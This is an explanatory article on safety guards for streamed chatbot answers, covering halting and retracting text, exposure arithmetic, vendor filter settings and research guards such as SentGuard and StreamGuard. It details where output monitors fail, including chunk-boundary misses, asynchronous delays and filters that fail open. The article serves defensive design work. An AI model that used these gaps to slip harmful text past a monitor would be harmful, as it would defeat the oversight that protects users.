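# Safety checks on streaming chatbot answers: halting generation and retracting displayed text

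## How an answer is generated, streamed and checked

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it. A safety check therefore has to work on unfinished text, and the user may have read part of it before the check finishes. If the check flags the text, the service can stop the answer partway, remove it from the screen, or pass the request to a different model.

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked Qwen, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Alibaba, "Who is the leader of China?" Its large language model (LLM) wrote two sentences naming Xi Jinping, and the server sent both to the browser. The page ended up showing only a notice, which began "There was an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" and went on to a content security warning about the output. The researchers know the full answer arrived because they recorded the traffic between server and browser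 as well as the page itself (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). In Qwen and two of the other services they studied, such an answer was sometimes visible for a moment before an error message replaced it.

Qwen's filter enforced Chinese censorship rules, but the same timing problem arises whatever a filter looks for, including malware or weapons instructions.

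### From the prompt to the screen

Suppose a user asks why onions make people cry. The client, which is the web page or app they are using, sends the question to the provider's server. Software there assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will read: the question, earlier messages, the provider's standing instructions, and sometimes a file or search results. It then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model also writes in tokens.

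The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers. The numbers inside the model as it processes a token are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which commonly contains 100,000 tokens or more. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

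A separate routine, the sampler, turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token. The usual conversion is the softmax function. If z_i is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Say the answer so far is "Onions release a", and only three tokens have a serious chance: "gas" with a logit of 4, "chemical" with 3 and "smell" with 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At a temperature of 0.5 the gap widens, and "gas" gets 88%. The sampler picks "gas", the software appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The part of the answer generated so far is the prefix, and in this ordinary loop it only ever grows. The model does not go back to change "gas" if the rest of the sentence turns out badly.

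Streaming means sending the answer to the user piece by piece while this loop is still running. The common method is server-sent events, a web standard that lets a server push short text messages to a page over HTTP, the protocol browsers already use. Each event is a few labelled lines, such as a type and some data, and ends with a blank line, as WHATWG's *Server-sent events* standard specifies. All five services that Ablove and colleagues examined stream their answers this way.

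The server sends tokens in chunks, and a chunk doesn't have to be exactly one token. In a sample stream published by OpenAI, a one-line joke about atoms arrives in twelve chunks, most of them a single word. One sample in Anthropic's *Streaming messages* has a chunk containing half a sentence about the weather in New York, and another has a chunk that starts and ends in the middle of a word. Chunking can also delay text for reasons unrelated to safety. When Claude, Anthropic's model, writes the inputs for an outside tool, the server waits until each input is complete before sending it.

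Anthropic's documentation also describes the order of events in a streamed answer. The first event carries an empty message. The next opens a block of text, a series of chunks fills it ("Hello", then "!"), and another event closes it. The server sends the reason generation ended only after the block closes. For an ordinary answer, the reason is that the model had finished its turn. A last event closes the message. Until almost the end of the stream, the client can therefore display text but has received no indication of whether it is complete.

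The client appends each chunk to the text already on the page. Often, another server sits between the model provider and the client. In Deno's example program *Stream a Claude response to the browser*, the developer's server receives each piece of text from Anthropic and forwards it to the browser as a new event. In a chatbot built this way, the text passes through two companies' servers, and either company can check it on its own servers.

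### What streaming saves and what it costs

Services stream answers because people dislike waiting. If a model starts writing after half a second and produces 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12.5 seconds to finish. Streaming lets the user start reading after half a second instead of looking at an empty screen until the answer is complete. Many people read more slowly than the model writes, so the rest of the delay hardly matters to them.

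Streaming also helps prevent timeouts, since a connection that stays silent for long may time out. Anthropic's software development kit requires streaming for requests that allow very long answers, but it also lets a program receive the stream in the background and return only the finished message. Sending text in pieces and displaying it in pieces are therefore separate decisions, and the decision about display is the one that matters for safety.

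Streaming makes an answer harder to check. When the server holds the complete answer before sending anything, a guard (a classifier that scores text for harm, separately from the chatbot's own judgement) can check all of it first. With streaming, the guard must either score a fragment or score the full text after the user has seen it. OpenAI warns developers that streaming makes moderation harder because "partial completions may be more difficult to evaluate". Its interface can return moderation scores for both the request and the generated output, but only after the full output is available, so a developer who streams text straight to the screen and uses those scores will learn that an answer was harmful only after the user has it.

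A streaming guard deals with this by scoring the prefix repeatedly during generation. How well it protects the user depends on a few quantities, all of them counted in tokens. The onset is the first token at which an answer becomes harmful. The detection delay is the number of tokens between the onset and the token at which the guard fires. The hold-back is the number of generated tokens that the server keeps from the user until a check has passed, and the exposure is the number of harmful tokens that the user sees before the system acts. If the guard scores each new token instantly, then

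exposure = max(0, detection delay + 1 − hold-back)

where the 1 stands for the onset token itself. Take an answer that turns harmful at token 40, with a guard that fires at token 58, a detection delay of 18. With no hold-back the user sees tokens 40 to 58, nineteen in all. A hold-back of ten cuts that to nine, and a hold-back of nineteen cuts it to zero. Real guards take time to run, and unless generation pauses for them the exposure will be somewhat larger than this.

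### Where a check can act

The earliest place to check is the prompt, before there is any answer for the user to see. A check there can cover more than the user's latest message. On the Fable models, Anthropic's most capable public models, the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. But a model can produce objectionable content in reply to a question that looks harmless, as Ablove and colleagues point out. Some of the services in their study also blocked requests after a web search returned results but before sending any of the answer.

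Once generation starts, a safety check can use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of the text. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation. It can also give a score before the sampler chooses the next token.

A check can change the answer without stopping it by adjusting the logits. If the software sets a token's logit to minus infinity, the softmax gives that token a probability of zero and the sampler cannot pick it. In the onion example, banning "gas" raises the probability of "chemical" from 26% to 88%. This works well for blocking a specific word, but harm rarely depends on one word, and a method that adjusts logits still needs a way to identify which continuations lead to harmful text.

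Activations and logits exist only where the model runs. A company serving its own model can access them, as can anyone running a model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download. A developer who pays for access to someone else's model mostly receives text. The chunks described in OpenAI's *Streaming events* include a field for log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the logits, but each chunk arrives after the sampler has selected the tokens in it.

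A guard can next score the answer after the token is converted to text and before the server sends it, which is called buffered filtering. In asynchronous filtering, the server sends the text immediately and the guard finishes scoring it later.

A check that finishes after the text has been sent can still halt generation, but it cannot recall what the client has received. The server-sent events standard has no command for recalling text, so the server can only send another event and rely on the client to act on it. One of WHATWG's examples is a stream with "add" and "remove" events, in which the page's code has to implement "remove".

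On the client, code in the page or app can hide text that has already arrived. In tests by Ablove and colleagues, Baidu's chatbot sent the full response to the browser, but the page displayed only a fragment, sometimes just a word or two. The researchers also cite 2011 research on an earlier case, TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China, which filtered keywords mostly on the user's own device. The client is the weakest place to block dangerous information, because the information is already on the user's machine.

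### Four interruptions that look alike

Imagine that a user asks for a text message that pretends to come from their grandmother's bank. The request can fail in four ways.

| What happens | What the user sees (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| The model declines in its own words | "I can't write a message that impersonates a bank. I can explain how to recognise one." |
| The service blocks the prompt | No answer at all, only a notice: "We can't process this request." |
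| The service halts generation | "Dear customer, we have noticed unusual activity on your", and below it: "Response stopped." |
| The service retracts the answer | The complete message for two seconds, then an empty space and "Let's talk about something else." |

A model can decline a request without any guard being involved. Training has made the words of the refusal the likely continuation, and they are sampled and streamed like any others. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a refusal by the model itself as a standard text response, whereas a guard's intervention is marked in the event near the end of the stream that gives the reason for stopping. Software that counts only these markers will miss all refusals by the model itself.

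Servers report a blocked prompt in different ways. Qwen's server rejected the request with an HTTP error. DeepSeek's opened a stream as if an answer were coming, then sent a content-filter code instead of text. A guard that fires on the first few tokens of an answer, while the server is still holding them back, also leaves the screen empty, so an empty screen doesn't prove that the prompt triggered the block.

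A halt stops generation partway and leaves the text already shown to the user in place. Anthropic treats that text as delivered and charges for the tokens streamed before the block. The service may then fall back to another model, which answers the request or continues the response. Claude's apps do this by default for most blocked Fable requests and display a notice about the switch. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

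Retraction removes or replaces text already shown to the user. DeepSeek's app became known for it in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) described the app typing out information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and then deleting it. The difference between a halt and a retraction matters to users who want to continue from a partial answer. In March 2026, users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its Gemini models, complained on the company's developer forum that retractions had replaced halts. In the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* they recall that a filter used to cut a story off at the point of the violation. One posted a fantasy scene that had stopped at "fire spe…", where the writer could still ask the model to continue. Now, they wrote, the whole response vanished. One user reported losing an answer about a child eating ice cream with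 his mother in a café. If the account is right, this was a false alarm, in which a guard fired on a harmless answer. The evidence for the AI Studio change is all user testimony, and someone who appears to be Google staff replied that they had not seen the change and asked for a recording.

Users can't reliably tell from the wording on the screen which of the four has occurred. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, sometimes broke off an answer and ended it with a stock apology that looked like part of the response, so a halt could look like a refusal by the model. When DeepSeek blocked a prompt, the page showed no warning, and Ablove and colleagues needed the network traffic to distinguish the block from a retraction or the model's own refusal. Qwen sometimes flashed a warning about sensitive content but left the answer in place. Some answers also break off for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's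 servers may send an error in the middle of a stream when they are overloaded, and unless the client explains the error, the user sees only a partial answer.

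## Holding text back or showing it before it is checked

A provider that streams answers has to choose among three release policies, which differ in how long the server holds text before sending it. In whole-answer checking, the server holds the answer until the guard has passed the complete text. In chunked release, the server holds only the newest stretch, perhaps a sentence or 200 tokens, and sends it once the guard has passed it. In parallel checking, also called asynchronous filtering, the server sends each token immediately and stops the stream if the guard later flags the text.

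OpenAI publishes Guardrails, a library of checks that developers can add to their own apps. By default, every check finishes before any output appears. If a developer turns streaming on, the checks run while the output is being displayed, and OpenAI warns that violating text "may briefly appear" before they finish. The library does not offer chunked release. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends the default where compliance is critical and streaming for low-risk apps that need to respond quickly.

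Whole-answer checking can mean a long wait. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings for 20 requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first text arrived after an average of 3.7 seconds (7.4 at worst) with whole-answer checking and 0.55 seconds (0.93 at worst) with parallel checking. NVIDIA did not time chunked release, where the wait depends mostly on the size of the chunk.

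### How many harmful tokens the user sees

The earlier formula for exposure left out the time a guard takes to run, during which the model keeps writing.

Let d be the number of harmful tokens in the answer when the model writes the one that sets off the guard. This includes the onset token, so d is the detection delay plus one. If the verdict takes L seconds and the model writes r tokens a second, the model adds rL more tokens before the verdict arrives. The answer then contains d + rL harmful tokens. If the server always keeps back the newest B tokens, the user has seen

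exposure = max(0, d + rL − B)

and every answer starts B/r seconds later than it would have.

Suppose d is 7, the verdict takes 0.2 seconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The model writes 10 more tokens while the guard is working, so the user sees 17 harmful tokens if there is no hold-back. With a hold-back of 20 tokens, the user sees none, but every answer, including the harmless ones, starts 0.4 seconds later.

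The smallest hold-back that prevents all exposure is d + rL tokens, which delays the answer by d/r + L seconds. In the example, that is 17 tokens and 0.34 seconds. A model four times as fast would need a hold-back of 47 tokens, but the delay would fall to about 0.24 seconds. Faster generation therefore makes parallel checking riskier but shortens the delay from holding text back.

The product rL also shows whether a guard can keep up. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents a streaming guard called StreamGuard, calculates it by dividing the guard's latency by the model's average time per token. If the result is below one, the verdict arrives before the next token goes out. At 50 tokens a second, that requires a verdict in under 20 milliseconds. The guard in the example takes 200 milliseconds. If it scored every token one at a time, it would get through five tokens a second while the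 model wrote 50, and its backlog would grow until the formula no longer applied. A buffer can't fix that because, as *Predict, Don't React* notes, the user would wait for the first text and then receive the rest at roughly the guard's speed. A slow guard has to score less often or score several prefixes at once.

The quantity d is the hardest to plan for because it varies from answer to answer. A guard may detect a slur from a single token but need a whole paragraph to detect a dangerous dose in otherwise sensible medical advice. The table keeps guard latency and model speed fixed and varies only d and the hold-back.

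| d | Tokens seen, no hold-back | Tokens seen, B = 20 | Tokens seen, B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| The guard never fires | all | all | all |
| Delay before every answer | none | 0.4 s | 1 s |

A hold-back of 20 covers answers with d up to 10. If a guard's median d is 7, half of the harmful answers have a d of 7 or more, and the median doesn't show how much more. A provider who wants to promise that users will see no harmful text needs to know the largest d the guard will ever produce. No such number exists for answers the guard misses entirely, and checking the whole answer doesn't help with those either.

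The formula also counts every token after the onset as harmful, even though an answer can return to harmless text. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), which studies the same problem in video, counts only the harmful frames and reports the looser count separately. It pairs exposure with the probability that the guard interrupts a harmless stream. A second measure like this is necessary because a guard that halted every answer at the first token would score perfectly on exposure alone.

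Unlike a fixed-length hold-back, chunked release sends no text until the guard has checked it, so a slow guard makes the user wait but doesn't increase exposure. Harmful text can still get through at the end of a chunk. If chunks are 20 tokens long and the guard needs seven harmful tokens to fire, it will miss harm that starts in the last six tokens of a chunk. The user then reads up to six harmful tokens before the guard fires on the next chunk. If the harm is equally likely to start anywhere in a chunk, this happens 30% of the time with 20-token chunks and 3% of the time with 200-token chunks. At either chunk size, the guard has to see the end of the previous chunk along with the new one, or it may miss harm split between them.

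A filter that looks for fixed patterns has a simpler version of this problem. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) has the filter add each new chunk to the text so far, make its decision, and only then release the chunk. A filter that releases first may recognise the same patterns, but only after sending the chunk that completes them. Chunk boundaries can also create false matches. In one of Frost's examples, the rule looks for the separate words "color" and "shape", and a chunk ending in "color" seems to match the first until the next chunk starts with "s" and turns it into "colors". When "color" does match and the filter withholds a later "shape", the user has already read "color". Frost's filter made the same decision as a full rescan of the text in all 101,653 test cases, but the guarantee covers only the chunk that completes a pattern written in advance, and doesn't extend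 to harm that depends on meaning.

### What Azure, Bedrock and NeMo Guardrails do

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, uses chunked release by default. The service fills a buffer with text, runs its filters on that text, and either sends it or blocks it and returns an error. It repeats this until the answer ends. The user receives text in buffer-sized blocks instead of token by token.

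The alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, checks text in parallel with displaying it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* guarantees a violation signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, after which the stream stops. At roughly four characters per token in English, that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing at 50 tokens a second. By then, a user could have read a complete recipe or a short set of instructions.

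While the answer streams, the service also sends messages containing only verdicts on text it has already sent. Each verdict gives the start and end positions of the checked text and how far the filters have got. In Microsoft's sample, someone asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" and the words go out token by token. A later message reports that the filters found no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm in characters 65 to 1,056. The next message flags the same characters as protected material and the stream ends, but the lyrics are already on the screen. The app can use the positions to work out which text to remove, but the developer has to write the code that removes it. Microsoft strongly recommends doing so, and warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, may not cover text flagged late as protected material.

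Microsoft has loosened the rules on who may use the Asynchronous Filter. When Microsoft (2023) announced it, customers had to apply and be "trusted" users with an approved purpose, such as summarisation or code generation. In 2024 it was still a preview for approved customers. According to a third-party copy of Microsoft's *Content streaming*, it is now generally available to all customers, though turning it on requires permission to change the account's filtering policies.

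Azure's filters can also fail to run. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filters are down or cannot finish in time, Microsoft lets the request complete without filtering, and the only sign is an error code in the response. An app that ignores the code will treat unchecked text as checked, so a developer who would rather show nothing has to test for the error and withhold the answer.

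Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers the same two policies under different names. In its default synchronous mode, Bedrock Guardrails buffers one or more chunks and scans them before sending them on. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks later chunks once it finds a problem. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* gives no limit on this delay, whereas Azure's limit is 1,000 characters. Developers select asynchronous mode with a single field in the request.

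Bedrock's asynchronous mode does not support masking, which replaces a sensitive detail such as a phone number with a placeholder and lets the rest of the answer through. Masking only works if the guard checks the text before the user sees it, so developers who need it have to use the default synchronous mode. If a bank streams asynchronously, the guard can stop an answer after an account number has appeared, but it can't mask the number. Besides lowering exposure, synchronous mode can therefore save an answer that asynchronous mode could only cut short.

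Some products have a separate setting for chunk size. For Bedrock's agents, which use a model and outside tools to carry out tasks, the guard checks the text every 50 characters by default, or about every 12 tokens. A larger interval means larger chunks and fewer calls to the guard, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*.

NeMo Guardrails has the opposite defaults to Azure and Bedrock. Checks on streamed output are off until the developer enables them. The stream_first setting is then on by default, so the client receives each chunk before the checks run on it. If a check fails, the stream ends with an error message. With stream_first off, the toolkit uses chunked release and the user never sees the blocked chunk. A developer who enables the checks and changes nothing else therefore gets parallel checking, possibly without realising it.

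NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens of the previous chunk carried over as context. The second check covers tokens 151 to 400, of which only tokens 201 to 400 are new to the user. The overlap helps with harm that straddles a boundary, but no check runs until the chunk is full. If an answer turns harmful at the first token of a chunk, the user may see about 200 harmful tokens under the default settings, even if the guard could have recognised the harm after seven. In the exposure formula, d therefore has to include the wait for the next check.

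NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a blog post promoting the feature, says checking chunk by chunk ensures partial outputs "don't expose unsafe content". That is wrong for the configuration in the post, which has stream_first on. The post says elsewhere that objectionable text might already have reached the user and that the calling application is responsible for handling it.

Turning stream_first off removes most of this exposure but restores much of the wait. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes four seconds to fill, plus the time for the check. NVIDIA's suggested "safety-first" settings use 300-token chunks, which take six seconds. Any answer shorter than the chunk is, in effect, checked whole. The suggested low-latency settings use 50-token chunks but leave stream_first on, so they reduce exposure without preventing it. A developer could combine 50-token chunks with stream_first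 off, which would delay the first text by about a second plus the check. For many chatbots that seems a better compromise than either of NVIDIA's examples, provided the guard can judge such short pieces.

### How much text to check at a time

A guard that runs on every token can flag a violation soonest, but each token requires a guard call and rarely changes the meaning much. A guard that runs once on the whole answer has full context but can't intervene before the answer is complete. Checking fixed-size chunks is a compromise between the two. NVIDIA says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give checks better context, such as for detecting invented facts, while chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but may miss violations that span a chunk boundary.

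Frequent checks take a lot of computation if the software rereads the whole prefix each time, because the total work grows with the square of the answer's length. Frost measured this for pattern matching on 16,384 characters. With 64-character chunks, rescanning took 97 milliseconds, while a method that continued from where it had stopped took 30. With 512-character chunks, rescanning took 12 milliseconds and was faster than the other method. Language-model guards need different amounts of computation, but they also reread less text when they run less often.

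A fixed chunk can also end mid-sentence, so the guard has to judge an incomplete sentence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, proposed checking at sentence boundaries instead. Their guard, SentGuard, is a small Qwen model with four billion parameters, trained further on safety data. The server collects tokens in a hidden buffer until a sentence ends, then gives the guard the user's question and the whole answer so far. While the guard checks the text, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer. If the text passes, the server shows the checked sentence, so the display stays about one sentence behind the model.

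The software splits text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and makes no exception for decimals, abbreviations or web addresses. The resulting "sentences" average about ten tokens, so "clauses" would be a more accurate word. At 50 tokens a second, the first clause would appear roughly a quarter of a second after the model started writing, including the time for the check.

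Because the guard checks text while the model keeps writing, the checks add little to the time an answer takes to finish. The researchers estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 clauses, with a guard that took 36 milliseconds per call. Pausing the model for each check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the checks add only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because the guard finishes checking each clause before the model finishes writing the next, so only the last check delays the answer. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes clauses faster than the guard can check them, and the delay rises to about a tenth of a second. It would probably be longer on a busy live service, since the simulation leaves out queues and network delays.

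To train and test the guard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of about 62,000 labelled examples. About 8,900 are full conversations, and the rest are conversations cut off partway through the answer. In harmful conversations, a label marks the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. A conversation cut off before that sentence counts as safe, and one cut off just after it counts as unsafe. This teaches the guard to leave an answer alone until something harmful appears.

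On average over StreamSafe and four other benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two clauses and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. The results don't give a rate for everyday use, which is probably lower because these benchmarks contain many replies to provocative questions. Even a 4.5% rate would be intolerable in ordinary conversations, because it would mean interrupting about one harmless answer in 22. The researchers counted every "uncertain" verdict as unsafe, which catches harm earlier but causes more false alarms.

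SentGuard detected harm much earlier than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard designed to score every token. On WildGuardTest, it flagged 88.7% of unsafe answers within two clauses, against 52.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. This is limited evidence for checking by sentence, because the test revealed each answer to the guards clause by clause and so compared differently trained guards on the same unit of text. Training made a large difference. When the researchers trained SentGuard only on full answers, it flagged 61.3% within two clauses. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised slightly fewer false alarms than SentGuard on both WildGuardTest and XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous and their harmful counterparts, although one might expect more from a guard that judges fragments.

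These detection figures also can't be used as values of d, because they count clauses from the start of the answer, whereas exposure depends on the distance from the onset of harm. A flag in the second clause may have come too late if the first was already harmful, or too early if the harm only began in the fifth, yet both count as successes. A provider choosing a hold-back would need delays measured from the onset, especially the longest ones, and StreamSafe's labels would allow that measurement. On WildGuardTest, 5.6% of unsafe answers had not set off SentGuard after six clauses, but this figure doesn't separate slow detections from answers in which the harm came late.

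Stopping early saves computation. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after processing less than 5% of their tokens, which saved about 450 tokens of generation per answer. But the buffer protects the user only from clauses that the guard flags. If SentGuard passes a harmful clause and flags only the next one, the first is already on the screen. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not eliminate all exposure.

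## Judging whether an unfinished answer is harmful

A streaming guard's score can measure either whether the text generated so far already contains harm (detection) or how likely the finished answer is to be harmful (forecasting). The two usually agree once harmful text has appeared, because that text remains in the finished answer. They can differ before then, or when later text changes the meaning of earlier text.

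Suppose a user asks for a sample text message from a bank, and the model has written "Dear customer, we have noticed unusual activity on your account. To protect your money, please". The message could continue with "call the number on the back of your card", an ordinary warning, or "reply with your card number and PIN", which would make it phishing. The two versions are identical up to "please", so any guard has to give them the same score at that point. A detector should score both low, while a forecaster's score should depend on how often such messages turn into phishing. If 30 in 100 do, the right forecast is 0.3.

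### Why a label for the whole answer misleads a guard

Most publicly available safety datasets give each answer a single label, harmful or harmless. The easiest way to train a streaming guard is to copy that label to every prefix of the answer. The guard then trains on "Dear customer" labeled as harmful in the phishing message and harmless in the bank's warning. *Predict, Don't React* points out that copying labels marks even openings like "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever an unsafe answer starts with them.

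Copied labels do contain some information. If the shared opening appeared many times in the training data and 30% of its endings were phishing, the score that minimises the usual training loss would be 0.3, which is a correct forecast. But long prefixes rarely repeat, so most appear only once, with a label of 0 or 1 instead of a proportion. The proportions in the training data also differ from those in real use. In FineHarm, a dataset described below, 44% of the answers are harmful. A guard that learned from such data how often "Dear customer" leads to harm would greatly overestimate the risk of ordinary messages.

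In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training the same guard with different labels. On one benchmark, the guard raised 137 false alarms and missed 10 harmful answers with copied labels. With labels refined token by token, it raised 38 false alarms and missed 31 harmful answers. The copied labels mainly made the scores for unfinished text less accurate, as a comparison of F1 shows. F1 is a measure out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. When only the score at the last token counted, F1 was 92.7 with copied labels and 93.7 with refined ones. When a high score at any token was enough to flag the answer, as in streaming, F1 was 87.7 with copied labels and 93.6 with refined ones.

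ADTGuard refines its labels without human help. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer has the target 1. After each round, the software looks at where the guard's own score rose and treats those rises as evidence of the onset. The target for token t in the next round is

q_t = β + (1 − β) c_t

where c_t is the share of the total rise that has happened by token t, and β falls from 1 to 0 over the five rounds. Say the guard scored five tokens 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. A quarter of the rise came at the second token and the rest at the fourth, so c is 0, 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1. With β at 0.5, the targets are 0.5, 0.625, 0.625, 1 and 1. With β at 0, the first token's target falls to 0, and the guard no longer learns that the opening is harmful. Harmless answers keep a target of 0 throughout.

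The method needs much less labelling, but it depends on the guard's initial predictions. If the score rises at the wrong word in the first round, later rounds will reinforce the mistake. The F1 scores don't reveal such mistakes because they count whole answers, regardless of where the guard flagged them. Compared with four separate guard models, including Qwen3Guard-Stream and SentGuard, ADTGuard had the highest streaming F1 on four of five benchmarks. It reads the chatbot's activations, so only someone running the model can use it, and it made a 1,024-token answer take about 12% longer. Anthropic's classifiers also learn from labels for the finished answer, but with smoothing and a different loss function.

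### Labelling the point where harm begins

Training a detector directly requires labels that mark where the harm in each training answer starts. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether each sentence was harmful, then counted every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. In "reply with your card number and PIN", this rule marks "reply", "card", "number" and "PIN". The researchers had first tried comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored version, and then asking a capable model to pick out the harmful words, but neither gave reasonable labels.

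The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. The labels are crude, since they mark harmless words such as "card" as harmful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that grammar can't capture every way text can do harm. But the labels don't mark the harmless sentences in a harmful answer as harmful. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, only 46% of the sentences and a third of the words were harmful.

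The streaming content monitor (SCM), the guard trained on FineHarm, learns from the word labels and the label for the whole answer. Training also penalizes it when its judgments of the tokens and the whole answer conflict, for example when it judges an answer harmful but finds no harmful token in it. SCM halts generation once it has flagged k tokens anywhere in the answer, with k chosen between 1 and 10 on separate validation data. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, ranged from 95.6 to 97.9 depending on model size. On average, it triggered a halt after 18% of a harmful answer's tokens.

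Like SentGuard's figures, that 18% is measured from the start of the answer, so it isn't a detection delay. SCM's early success may also come partly from reading the prompt. In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers reply to harmful prompts. Guessing that an answer is harmful exactly when its prompt is, without reading the answer, would be right about 79% of the time.

SCM also partly predicts where an answer is heading. Li and colleagues designed the training so that each token's score would reflect what might come next. In one of their examples, an answer first condemns poaching, then turns with "However" to people determined to do it anyway. The monitor responds to "However", which comes just before the harmful part.

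The labels in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) are closer to detection. To find where a harmful answer became harmful, the team cut it off after each token and had several models continue it. A token could count as the onset only if at least 85% of these continuations led to an unsafe or controversial answer. A judge model, given only the text up to that token and told not to guess what came next, also had to classify the text as already unsafe. The judge was necessary because some models drift into harmful text from almost any opening, so the continuations alone could mark a harmless word as the onset. The first token to pass both tests became the onset, and every later token was also labeled harmful.

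Qwen3Guard-Stream, the guard trained on these labels, flags an answer when it scores two tokens in a row as unsafe. Its F1 was only about two points lower than that of a related model that reads complete answers.

To test the timing, the team asked people to mark the sentence in which each of 813 answers became harmful, rather than the exact token, on which annotators seldom agree. In about 86% of the answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell within the marked sentence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Predict, Don't React* reports that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these answers. A rule that flagged the first word of every answer would therefore score higher than the guard, at 91%. In about 67% of 569 answers that included the model's reasoning before its reply, the guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens.

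### Forecasting the finished answer

StreamGuard, the guard in *Predict, Don't React*, is trained to forecast. Its target for a prefix is

V(prefix) = average of h(prefix + continuation)

where the average runs over the ways the answer might continue, and h is a judge's harm score for the finished answer, from 0 to 1. For each training prefix, four models write four continuations each, and Qwen3Guard's whole-answer model scores the 16 results. If 5 of the 16 bank messages ended in phishing and the judge scored those 1 and the others 0, the target after "please" would be 5/16, or about 0.31. After "reply with your card number and PIN", nearly every finished message would be phishing, and the target would be close to 1. A good forecaster therefore usually detects present harm as well. The continuations are needed only in training. In use, the guard scores the prefix directly.

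A forecast depends on which models write the continuations it averages. When a small Llama model wrote them all, the guard caught 93.8% of the timing test's harmful answers on time and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the harmless answers in XSTest. With only a small Qwen model, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The main version therefore uses a mix of two Llama and two Qwen models. If a provider's chatbot behaves unlike any of these models, the forecasts may be too high or too low.

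On the same 813 answers, StreamGuard fired by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases, against 89.9% for a Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size, and missed 4.9%, against 7.9%. A flag before the harmful sentence counts as on time, and all 813 answers are harmful, so this test doesn't show whether a guard fires too readily. On XSTest, which measures false alarms, the two were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. Among smaller models, the three-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 6.0% of harmless answers, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.9%. Forecasting seems to catch a few more harmful answers, without clearly reducing false alarms.

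The researchers also tried using the worst of the 16 continuations as the target, rather than the average. The guard then fired on time in 95.1% of cases, but its false-alarm rate on XSTest rose to 6.8%. Almost any opening can be continued in a harmful way, so using the worst continuation as the target makes the guard interrupt more harmless answers.

### Quotations and final steps

Suppose a history teacher asks for a lesson on propaganda. The answer opens with a slogan that calls a minority "vermin", then explains where the slogan came from and why it was false. Just after the quotation, the text so far contains hateful words and no rebuttal. A detector that takes the teacher's request into account might let it pass, but some training methods make that harder. The training labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream never return to safe after the point where harm begins, and ADTGuard's training penalises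 a harm score that falls. A detector that predicts how the answer will continue should do better, because nearly every likely continuation is a rebuttal.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the rest of an answer only when a detector flags a token. The paper gives the example of a guard that blocks the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, even though the text is about preventing overdoses. A small streaming guard scores every token. When it flags one, a second copy of the model, with extra training, summarizes how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the whole answer, and gives its own verdict. Generation stops only if both verdicts are unsafe. To train the second copy, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write summaries and reasoning for answers cut off at random points, then filtered out summaries that didn't match the real continuation.

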